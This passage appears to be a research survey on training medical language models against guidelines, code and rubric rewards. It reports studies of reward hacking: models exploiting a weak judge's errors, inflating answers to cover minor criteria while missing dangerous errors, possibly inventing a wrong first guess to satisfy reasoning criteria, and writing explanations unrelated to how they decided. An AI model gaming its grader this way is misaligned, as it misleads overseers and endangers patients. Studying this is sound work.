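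Putting guideline text in the prompt helped MedGuideX's base model much less, by under one point. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues gave each model the exact tree its question came from, while Shen and colleagues searched for passages with similar words and tested the model on diagnosis. Access to a guideline helps most when someone has already identified the right one. Both teams also found that training on the guideline itself, without worked cases, was usually a poor way to teach the guideline.

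In *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026), software stores the decision tree and prompts a language model with one question at a time. At a fork, the question might be whether the patient has a thunderclap headache, a severe headache that starts suddenly. The model answers yes or no, and the software moves to the next fork. If a diagnosis requires two of three features, the model judges each feature separately and the software counts them. The software also logs every answer, so a doctor can find where a wrong decision began.

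Deng and colleagues used a language model to build trees from guidelines on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer, then corrected the trees by hand. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis required. It was also less precise about time limits, such as how many weeks symptoms must have lasted.

In tests with GPT-4o on 323 fictional patients, the system never missed a patient who needed a referral, and its F1 scores for this decision were between 0.90 and 1.00. High scores were easy to get because nearly all the patients needed a referral. A program that referred everybody would score 0.87 on headache, 0.97 on prostate cancer and 1.00 on back pain. The headache results imply that the system referred more than 20 of the 30 headache patients who did not need it.

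Choosing the right action for each patient was harder, with F1 scores of 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. Prostate decisions mostly depend on blood-test thresholds. Back pain decisions depend on timing, such as whether the pain has not improved after several weeks, and the model sometimes combined the dates wrongly. Headache notes list many symptoms the patient does not have, as in "denies neurological deficits", and the model often recommended a referral anyway. The model made these mistakes while reading the notes, so a better tree would not correct them.

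### Which parts should stay as code?

A program can apply a guideline's written rules directly, whereas a trained model applies them from memory. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compares language models with code. In the paper's system, MedDEx, a language model reads the record, code makes the decisions, and the language model writes the treatment plan. Code also made the decisions in Arden Syntax and PROforma, which the paper cites as forerunners.

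In one case, a surgeon has removed a patient's lung tumour, which was 1.8 cm across. The model extracts the tumour's size, the completed surgery, one lymph node with cancer and a mutation in the EGFR gene. Code then calculates the cancer's stage from the tumour, the lymph nodes and any distant spread. Because there is no distant spread and the surgery is complete, the code selects the guideline section on treatment after surgery. The model reads only that section and recommends osimertinib, a drug for cancers with this mutation, for at least three years. The patient's own doctor had made the same choice.

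Lu and colleagues also isolated the choice of section. They gave a language model and the code the same facts and the correct stage, and had each choose among nine treatment scenarios:

| Method of choosing | Exact scenario | Broad group of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Model with the written rules as well | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Model with the rules and step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
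| Code | 79.9% | 94.2% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the model found the right group of scenarios as often as the code did, but it found the exact scenario less often. Adding nine worked examples reduced its accuracy on the exact scenario to 35.4%. The models in the study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a much larger model might follow the same written rules more reliably.

The code did much worse when it depended on facts that the language model extracted. Its exact score was 67.0% when the model supplied the facts in fixed fields, but 24.7% when the model supplied a free-text summary and its own estimate of the stage. The stage calculator had the same difficulty. It got the full stage right for only 26.9% of patients when it used facts that one small model had extracted from English records. The model alone got 8.1% right, so the calculator helped, but most of the remaining errors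 probably came from the facts it received. This is the same data binding problem as Arden's curly braces, except that a language model now supplies the data.

MedDEx's lead over the alternatives depends on the test. On one set of questions, it agreed with the reference answers 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best alternative. MedDEx had an advantage on that test because Lu and colleagues compiled its rules from the same guideline decision trees that supplied the reference answers. On the MedGUIDE questions, its lead was less than half a point because the rules could leave several options, and the language model had to choose among them.

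Thresholds, arithmetic and the order in which rules apply are best suited to code, which handles them exactly, with little compute, and is easier to revise than a trained model. If the FDA changed metformin's kidney-function limit, a programmer could edit one number, while a model that had learned the old limit would need new training and testing. A language model is better suited to reading a doctor's notes, though its reading needs checking. A model trained like MedGuideX can still be useful for questions that no function covers.

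Rules written as code can still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write MedDEx's rules. The researchers then tested and reviewed them, but say this was not independent clinical validation. MedDEx also fills in default values when some information is missing. Its final rule classes any remaining patient without distant spread as suitable for surgery, so a patient could be classed that way because the model missed an affected lymph node. A safer program would stop and request the missing result.

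Even when given the correct stage, the code disagreed with the reference scenario for about a fifth of the patients. Software assigned the reference scenarios by searching the doctors' treatment plans for keywords, so some disagreements may be due to mistakes by that software, and others to errors in the extracted facts or the rules. In some cases, the doctor may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline. In all these cases, a reward based on the code's output would penalise a model for agreeing with the doctor.

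## Professional norms used to grade reasoning steps, 2025 to 2026

MedGuideX made a correct diagnosis but gave an explanation that contradicted the patient's record. To catch a mistake like this, a developer needs a standard for the reasoning. Published standards often contain one, because many give reasons for their recommendations and a few set out the steps a professional should take. Since 2025, several teams have used this material to score how a medical model reaches its answer.

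### Scoring a model against a radiology panel's reasons

The American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria rate how suitable each kind of scan is for a particular kind of patient. Expert panels review the research, grade its quality and write a justification for each rating. By September 2025 the criteria covered 257 topics, including headache and low back pain.

Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, turned 30 of these topics into training data. Each entry names a condition, a variant of it and a procedure, and gives the panel's rating of "Usually Appropriate", "May Be Appropriate" or "Usually Not Appropriate". They excluded cases without a consensus, leaving about 1,800 entries. A language model then split each justification into short factual claims, with human oversight to catch invented or omitted claims.

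The model in training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, writes its reasoning and then a rating. Software converts every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 if the sentences mean nearly the same thing. For each of the panel's claims, the software finds the closest sentence in the model's reasoning. It averages these similarities, then multiplies the average by 1 if the model's rating is right and by 0 if it is wrong:

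$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{rating correct}] \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(p_i, m_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the embedding of the panel's claim $i$, $m_j$ is the embedding of the model's sentence $j$, and $N$ is the number of claims. A separate reward covers the format of the answer.

Suppose the question is whether to order an MRI scan for someone with new low back pain and no warning signs, and the panel's rating is "Usually Not Appropriate". The panel's justification contains three claims and the model has written two sentences. With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

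| Panel's claim | Model: "The pain will probably go away" | Model: "Healthy backs often look abnormal" | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new back pain improves within weeks | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Scans often show harmless changes | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| An early scan rarely changes treatment | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The last column averages 0.70, so the model scores 0.70 if it gives the panel's rating. If it instead adds a good reason for scanning this particular patient and answers "May Be Appropriate", it scores 0. An answer with the panel's rating but mostly irrelevant reasons, with an average similarity of 0.30, would score higher.

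The reward therefore measures resemblance to the panel's stated reasons, and counts it only when the conclusion agrees. The software uses only the closest match to each claim, so adding sentences, even false ones, never lowers the score if the rating is right. Embeddings also often place a sentence close to its negation. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that their method may overlook logical errors and clinical nuances.

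They multiplied by the rating because they wanted valid reasoning to lead to the correct decision. Without that condition, a model could earn points for repeating the panel's arguments and then recommend the wrong scan. Posterior GRPO, a similar scheme for programming, rewards the quality of reasoning only when the final program is correct, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The condition is easier to defend for a program that has to pass tests than for a medical decision on which good doctors differ. A reward can also treat the reasoning and the final answer separately. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, has a separate score level for good reasoning that ends in the wrong label.

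One clear advantage of leaving out the cases without a consensus is that training cannot penalise a model for siding with half of a divided panel. But those cases probably include many where weighing the considerations matters most. The model is not trained on them, and the test scores do not measure how it would handle them.

### What the reasoning reward added

Tziakouri and Menolascina compared four ways of training the same model. Three included summaries of the studies the panels had cited. About 64% of the entries were "Usually Not Appropriate", so the main measure was macro F1, which gives the three ratings equal weight. A judge model also scored the reasoning out of 10.

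| Version | Studies in the prompt | What the reward covers, besides format | Macro F1 | Reasoning score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Rating | 33.5% | 5.64 | 1.0 |
| Citations | Yes | Rating | 45.6% | 7.28 | 1.2 |
| LLM Eval | Yes | Rating, plus a judge model's score for the reasoning | 52.7% | 7.57 | 1.8 |
| MedReason-Embed | Yes | Similarity to the panel's claims, if the rating is right | 51.6% | 7.67 | 1.3 |

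MedReason-Embed gained 18 points over the baseline. About 12 of those points came with the added studies and only six with the reasoning reward. The added studies also account for most of the rise in the reasoning score. A judge model worked about as well as text similarity but slowed training.

The test entries came from the same 30 topics as the training entries. On four new topics, including epilepsy and ovarian cancer screening, MedReason-Embed's macro F1 was 44.5%, four points above the version with studies but no reasoning reward. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training scored 51.7%. It is therefore uncertain how much the small model learned about imaging in general. Both of the study's measures of reasoning were automatic, so there is no evidence on whether radiologists would prefer the trained model's explanations.

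### Checking each step against medical texts

Grading by text similarity requires a panel's justification for every case, which most medical questions don't have. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate model to grade each reasoning step, giving it relevant passages from guidelines and other medical literature.

The usual automatic way to label a step is to have a model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This is inexpensive, but it makes the label depend on the outcome. On a hard question, a sound first step can get a low label because the model keeps making mistakes in later steps.

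Yun and colleagues gave a large language model the question, the correct answer, the retrieved passages and the full reasoning, and had it mark each step right or wrong. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these marks. The trained grader receives the passages but not the correct answer. It scores each step between 0 and 1, and the lowest score becomes the score for the whole solution. Correct steps therefore cannot make up for a dangerous one, as they can in a weighted rubric.

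One example concerns polyhydramnios, an excess of fluid around a fetus. The model's first four reasoning steps were sound, but the fifth gave a certain blockage in the fetus's urinary tract as a possible cause. A retrieved passage stated that this blockage leads to too little fluid, and the grader's scores dropped sharply from the fifth step onwards.

To compare the labels, the team had medical experts annotate 180 steps from six questions. On the three easier questions, the language model's marks had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts', and the labels from the two continuation-based methods had correlations of 0.64 and 0.70. On the three harder questions, the language model's correlation was 0.71, while the other two fell to 0.34 and 0.31. The difference is large, but the sample is only six questions.

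The grader's effect on answers was smaller. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, an ordinary Llama model got 68.8% of its individual attempts right. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by the grader's scores raised it to 78.2%, so simple voting produced almost two-thirds of the gain. Yun and colleagues also trained a model on the solutions that the grader ranked highest, but its accuracy on individual attempts fell slightly, to 67.2%. The grader is useful for choosing among answers, but these results are poor evidence that it would work as a training reward. The team did not explore reinforcement learning in any depth.

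The paper's subtitle describes the rewards as "guideline-verified", which is a slight overstatement because a passage from a textbook or research paper can also support a step. The final score doesn't record which source supported a step or how strong its evidence was.

### Testing the graders

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often step graders are wrong. For each of 6,500 medical questions, it has one correct chain of reasoning and one with deliberate mistakes, for a total of 113,910 labelled steps. Language models inserted 14 types of mistake, such as removing a safety check, ignoring the patient's circumstances or considering too few diagnoses. In one example, the altered reasoning includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis of a tumour.

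Eighty-six Chinese physicians reviewed the material. Two physicians separately labelled a sample and agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. This is good agreement, although the mistakes were planted and may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and discarded 1,600 questions whose corrections did not pass. Some of those corrections may have been careless, but the rule also removes cases where the doctors were right and the models made the same mistake. Language models may therefore score higher on the test than they should.

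Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 general and medical models to grade the steps. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4% on a measure that averages the F1 scores for faulty and sound steps. A small Qwen model scored 86.6% after training on separate questions from the same project, but this comparison favours it because the same procedure produced the mistakes in its training data and in the test. Physician review of the training data raised the share of faulty steps the model caught by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on correct reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%.

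Even the trained grader missed nearly half of the errors where the reasoning skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of the missing safety checks. Omissions are hard to catch for a system that grades the steps on the page, and many professional norms are meant to prevent them. For example, a model may write several true sentences about diabetes and prescribe metformin without mentioning kidney function, and the grader has to detect that the kidney check is missing.

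### Norms for using evidence

A standard can also describe how to work. Evidence-based medicine, a method doctors learn for basing decisions on research, has five stages: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the decision. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned these stages into rewards for a model that can search a medical library before it answers.

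Clinicians helped develop 26 initial criteria, which a judge model then applied to 300 examples of reasoning. Software merged criteria that usually produced the same result and removed any that almost every example met or almost every example failed. A language model rewrote criteria that rarely applied. A medical expert reviewed and edited the 15 that remained. Removing a criterion that every example fails makes sense for training, since it can't separate better answers from worse ones. However, that criterion may also cover a part of the professional standard that current models are worst at.

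During training, the judge model scores each step only on the criteria relevant to it. It might check whether a search targets a specific gap in the model's knowledge, or whether a cited passage supports the claim attached to it. Software compares the step's score with those of other steps taken in a similar situation, then adds a small part of the result to the advantage from the final answer:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.05 \times A_{\text{process}}$$

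Suppose an attempt ends in a wrong answer and receives an advantage of −0.58, but one of its searches was good and receives a process advantage of 1.5. The search's total advantage is −0.505, so training still discourages it, but slightly less than the rest of the attempt. The radiology reward would give the search no credit.

Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen model on seven sets of medical questions. The table shows average accuracy:

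| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for the answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer, plus one process score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Answer, plus a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |
| Imitation of a stronger model, then answer only | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Imitation of a stronger model, then answer and step scores | 47.1% | 59.5% |

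Training with step scores beat answer-only training by 6.8 and 4.7 points, an average of about 5.8, although the paper's introduction gives 10.8. The gain fell to 1.1 and 2.1 points for models that had first been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so step rewards may partly teach habits that a model can also learn from good examples. Process rewards do not reliably help, since Shen and colleagues found that adding a judge's score for following guidelines lowered MedGuideX's average accuracy.

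Some of the criteria reward signs of careful thinking that a model could easily fake. The criterion on premature conclusions requires the model to name a tempting first idea, find the evidence against it and change its conclusion. A model that correctly identifies the disease straight away fails this criterion, so models could learn to invent a wrong first guess. Zhang and colleagues warn that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

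A few professional standards already define the steps of a task precisely enough for software to check them. One such task is judging a clinical trial's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) uses decision maps to lay out rules for this task from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. One map covers selective reporting, such as measuring an outcome in several ways and publishing only one of the results.

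*Beyond Outcome Verification* describes a training method in which fixed rules check each intermediate decision in such an assessment. A model trained this way had an F1 score 6.5% higher than that of a model rewarded only for the final label. The rules can check whether a rating follows from the earlier answers, without using a judge model. Somebody still has to decide whether knowing who got the drug could have influenced the measurements in a particular trial.

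### Rubrics built from retrieved evidence

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that bases rubrics on published medical evidence. For each user's question, the system searches a list of authoritative medical websites and merges the best passages into one summary. One language-model component splits the summary into single facts, and another works out what the user needs, including any missing information. A further component writes weighted criteria, and an auditor adds omitted facts and removes unsupported items.

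These rubrics covered 50.2% of the requirements experts wrote for 254 HealthBench conversations and 31.9% of those for a Chinese benchmark. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone covered roughly 41% and 29%. The component that analyses the user's needs contributed most consistently to coverage, so the improvement does not come from medical evidence alone.

Some of the missing requirements may be in sources that the search did not find. Others may come from tacit judgment, which no search can retrieve. The comparison cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

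When sources conflict, a language model resolves the conflict before any criterion is written, so a doctor who reads only the rubric cannot tell that the sources disagreed. FaithMed handles this better because its criteria give credit for naming a disagreement between sources, such as a difference in the recommended number of tetanus doses during pregnancy. Chen and colleagues used their rubrics to evaluate and improve finished answers but did not test them as a training reward.

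### Can a published norm stand in for a professional's approval?

All these methods save the cost of paying professionals to read the model's reasoning. The case for them is strongest when the alternative is the opinion of one or two doctors. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, and nobody can look up why a particular physician rejected an answer. The Appropriateness Criteria have identifiable publishers, and their panels include several specialties and explain their ratings. A radiologist who thinks a claim is wrong can challenge it in public.

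Published standards also grade their evidence, so a developer could give more weight to well-supported claims. But this information is easily lost. For example, Tziakouri and Menolascina's reward averages the panel's claims with equal weight, whether they come from a large trial or a few weak studies.

But standards go out of date. Before the FDA revised its kidney limits for metformin in 2016, a reward based on the drug's label would have penalised a model for reasoning like the doctors who wanted the change. Recommendations also differ between countries, which is why Shen and colleagues kept only American guidelines. A developer can reduce both problems by recording the date and country of each standard and retraining the model when a standard changes. FaithMed's searches could find newer advice without retraining, but only if somebody kept the library current. The experiments used a fixed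 collection.

Justified departures are harder to handle. None of these rewards has an equivalent of the exception reporting that British doctors used. The Appropriateness Criteria rate some scans "Usually Not Appropriate", which leaves room for unusual patients, so a doctor who orders one for a good reason is acting within the standard. The reward treats the usual answer as the only correct one and gives her reasoning a score of zero.

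A published norm may also not reflect how most of the profession works. Tziakouri and Menolascina cite a 2009 survey in which fewer than 1% of clinicians used the Appropriateness Criteria as their main reference. The criteria could still be right, and the doctors who ignore them may be ordering too many scans. But agreement with the criteria is much stronger evidence of what a panel endorsed than of what practising doctors would accept.

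A clinical note can also be free of errors without being the one physicians prefer. Wang et al. (2025) trained a step grader for clinical notes that distinguished high-quality notes from ones containing errors with 98.8% accuracy, but it picked the note physicians preferred only 56.2% of the time. Their preferences may partly concern length or style, so the second figure does not prove that the grader missed medical faults. It does suggest that a model could pass every check and still write notes that doctors would rather not use.

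Better judge models will not solve most of these problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates errors in applying a criterion from errors in the criterion itself, and points out that a better judge fixes only the first kind. If a norm leaves out a legitimate reason to scan a patient, a more accurate judge will penalise that reason more consistently. A published norm is therefore a reasonable substitute for professional approval of a general step, such as checking kidney function before prescribing metformin. Whether the step was done well for a particular patient is a separate question. Physician review improved MedPRMBench's grader, which is some evidence that professionals still help answer it.

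Another objection is that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. A model might recognise a familiar exam question, settle on the answer and then write an explanation that matches the guideline. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers does not prevent this. Rewarding the explanation as well could make it more convincing without changing how the model decides. One test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If a model still advises stopping metformin after someone changes the eGFR in its reasoning from 28 to 80, it probably was not relying on that number. A doctor who only reads the explanation cannot detect this either, so the objection applies equally when professionals grade the written reasoning.

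## What training against a rubric does to answers, 2025 to 2026

A model can raise its rubric score without giving better answers. It can learn which mistakes the judge model makes, or it can meet every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately.

The Scale AI team used GRPO to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. They checked the judges against a panel of three more capable models not used in the training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On a sample of medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B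 on 92.1%.

### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Every 25 training steps, the team tested the model on 300 questions and found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous test. They then calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

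If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 50, and the whole panel rejects credits worth 20 of that, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Part of the rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini may be arithmetic. A model that has stopped improving earns few new credits legitimately, so the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of its new credits. But the medical answers also got worse late in training. The panel's score for them rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, scored by a different judge, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained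 with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions, showed the same rise in exploitation.

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. Three kinds were about equally common, and a rubric on metformin could run into all of them:

- The judge accepts part of a criterion. The criterion is "says to stop metformin and explains why", and the answer only says to stop.
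- The judge infers something the answer never states. It credits a warning about lactic acidosis because the answer mentions "rare but serious side effects".
- The judge accepts the right topic in place of the exact claim. The criterion specifies an eGFR of 30, and the answer says "if your kidneys are weak".

GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

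Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion was to ask where the patient lived, and the judge gave full credit for a remark that guidelines differ between regions. The percentages depend on GPT-5.5 having deleted the right text, but the problem would still be serious after a generous allowance for bad edits.

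The stronger judge's exploitation rates of 15% to 21% are harder to interpret because the panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. GPT-OSS-120B therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of its measured exploitation may be the panel's errors.

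### Better scores and worse answers

The second measurement used the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The three panel models compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the original, untrained model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. Of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304.

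The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges had no rubric for the individual question, but Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate these qualities, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Those priorities are sensible for medical advice, but they count against the kind of answer the rubric encouraged. Judges told to value thoroughness might have preferred the trained model more often. No physicians compared the two models' answers.

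Better judging reduced the fall in the medical answers' overall rating after training, from 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge to 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B.

The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might mislead.

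During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the model met more presence-based criteria on a question, its answer also tended to contain more false claims. The proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed, so it seems to have made more errors mostly because it made more claims.

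This evidence is correlational, because the team did not test the explanation directly by retraining the model with more absence-based criteria. They also ran each training set-up only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generate from reference answers. A rubric drawn from a published standard might have a different balance, since guidelines and drug labels often specify what not to do, as the metformin label does in its first kidney clause.

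The checks on HealthBench address part of this concern because its physician-written criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench's questions, the reversal was smaller but still present. With ties excluded, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model in 487 of 718 cases, and judges without it preferred the original in 407. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the other questions.

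The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 31% while its overall rating on the same questions fell, so physician-written rubrics can also give higher scores to answers that strong judges rate as worse overall. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported after rubric training may therefore also overstate the improvement. The check does not show what would happen if a model trained on HealthBench's criteria, because this one trained only on machine-made ones.

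### Dangerous errors that cost nothing

A rubric with few absence-based criteria should also miss deliberately planted mistakes. *When Rubrics Fail* tested this on HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions, and a second model inserted one error into each answer without changing anything else. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, an invented study and a missed contraindication. A judge then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

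On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The researchers measured how often the original answer scored higher, counting ties as half, so 1 means it always did and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench did best, at 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, was close to chance. On HealthBench, the rubric favoured the original answer more than half the time for only three of the 13 error types.

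Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, assessed 117 of the altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics detected worst.

Rubric writers can foresee that an answer might recommend the wrong treatment, but not every number it might get wrong. The criterion "says to stop metformin if eGFR falls below 30" would catch an answer that gives the limit as 20, but "mentions monitoring kidney function" would not. A guideline compiled into a function, like those behind MedGuideX, would catch the wrong limit whenever a training question involved a patient with an eGFR between 20 and 30.

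A separate experiment in *When Rubrics Fail* supports the case for specific criteria. On a set of medical questions with subtle false answers, the researchers removed all the criteria that checked particular facts. Ties between the true and false answers rose from 3.6% to 39%.

The study tested only scoring and used planted errors, which may differ from those models make on their own. But if two answers in a group differ only in the dose and receive the same score, GRPO reinforces the dangerous answer as much as the safe one.

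### How minor points outweigh a dangerous mistake

Even a rubric that contains the crucial point can reward an answer that gets it wrong. Suppose a doctor asks what to do about a patient on metformin whose eGFR has fallen to 28. The label contraindicates the drug at this level. With invented weights, a rubric might score two answers like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: stop metformin | Answer B: halve the dose |
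|---|---|---|---|
| Says to stop metformin | 10 | met | not met |
| Suggests another diabetes drug | 3 | met | met |
| Says to monitor blood sugar after the change | 3 | met | met |
| Explains what eGFR measures | 4 | not met | met |
| Explains lactic acidosis | 4 | not met | met |
| Recommends repeating the kidney test | 3 | not met | met |
| Mentions diet and exercise | 3 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | **16/30 = 0.53** | **20/30 = 0.67** |

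Answer B wins even though it leaves the patient on a contraindicated drug and the rubric gives stopping that drug more than twice the weight of any other item. Its extra explanations are harmless, but a doctor asking this question probably doesn't need them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, and argues that training encourages it because a model can cover minor points more easily than it can make a difficult decision. To check this before doing any training, the research team edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer.

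They then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics from RubricHub and tested it on HealthBench. Its coverage score, based on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, based on HealthBench's general criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Several physicians had agreed on these general criteria, which mostly concern whether the answer suits the particular user.

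One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, and it agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another. When graded by a second judge, from the same family as the model that supplied the training rewards, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. Judges from two model families also compared whole answers without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained model in medicine.

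Among the other subjects, appropriateness fell by about 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing. The team could not fully explain the rise.

### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which divides a rubric into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels its points whatever else the answer contains.

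In the metformin example, the first three criteria could form a group about treatment and the other four a group about background. Answer A would still earn 16 points. Answer B would lose all its treatment points, including those for the replacement drug and the monitoring, and keep 14. Answer A, the safe one, would then score higher, by 0.53 to 0.47.

The team compared this method with several alternatives, each trained three times:

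| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with triple weight for critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone does not explain the fall. Giving the critical criteria more weight did not help either. Giving each answer a single rating against the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating worked best.

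Mahmoud and colleagues blame what rubrics omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames how developers add up the verdicts on individual criteria. The second paper's figures suggest that both are partly right. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way verdicts are combined matters. The team also kept the weighted sum and added one criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, and using the criterion with ProRubric raised the score to 43.1. The team did not count the criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles the ones that measure appropriateness.

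Even the combined version scored well below the untrained model, partly because the reward still adds up the groups of criteria. In a published example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233, and the group for recognising the emergency has a weight of 59. An answer that fails this group but satisfies the other three still earns 75% of the reward.

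Grouping can also cause an answer to lose all credit for a group because of a minor omission. In the same example, the emergency group fails if the answer doesn't mention avoiding food and drink, which matters if the patient needs surgery. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but omits this advice would get no credit for recognising the emergency.

### Changing the rubric during training

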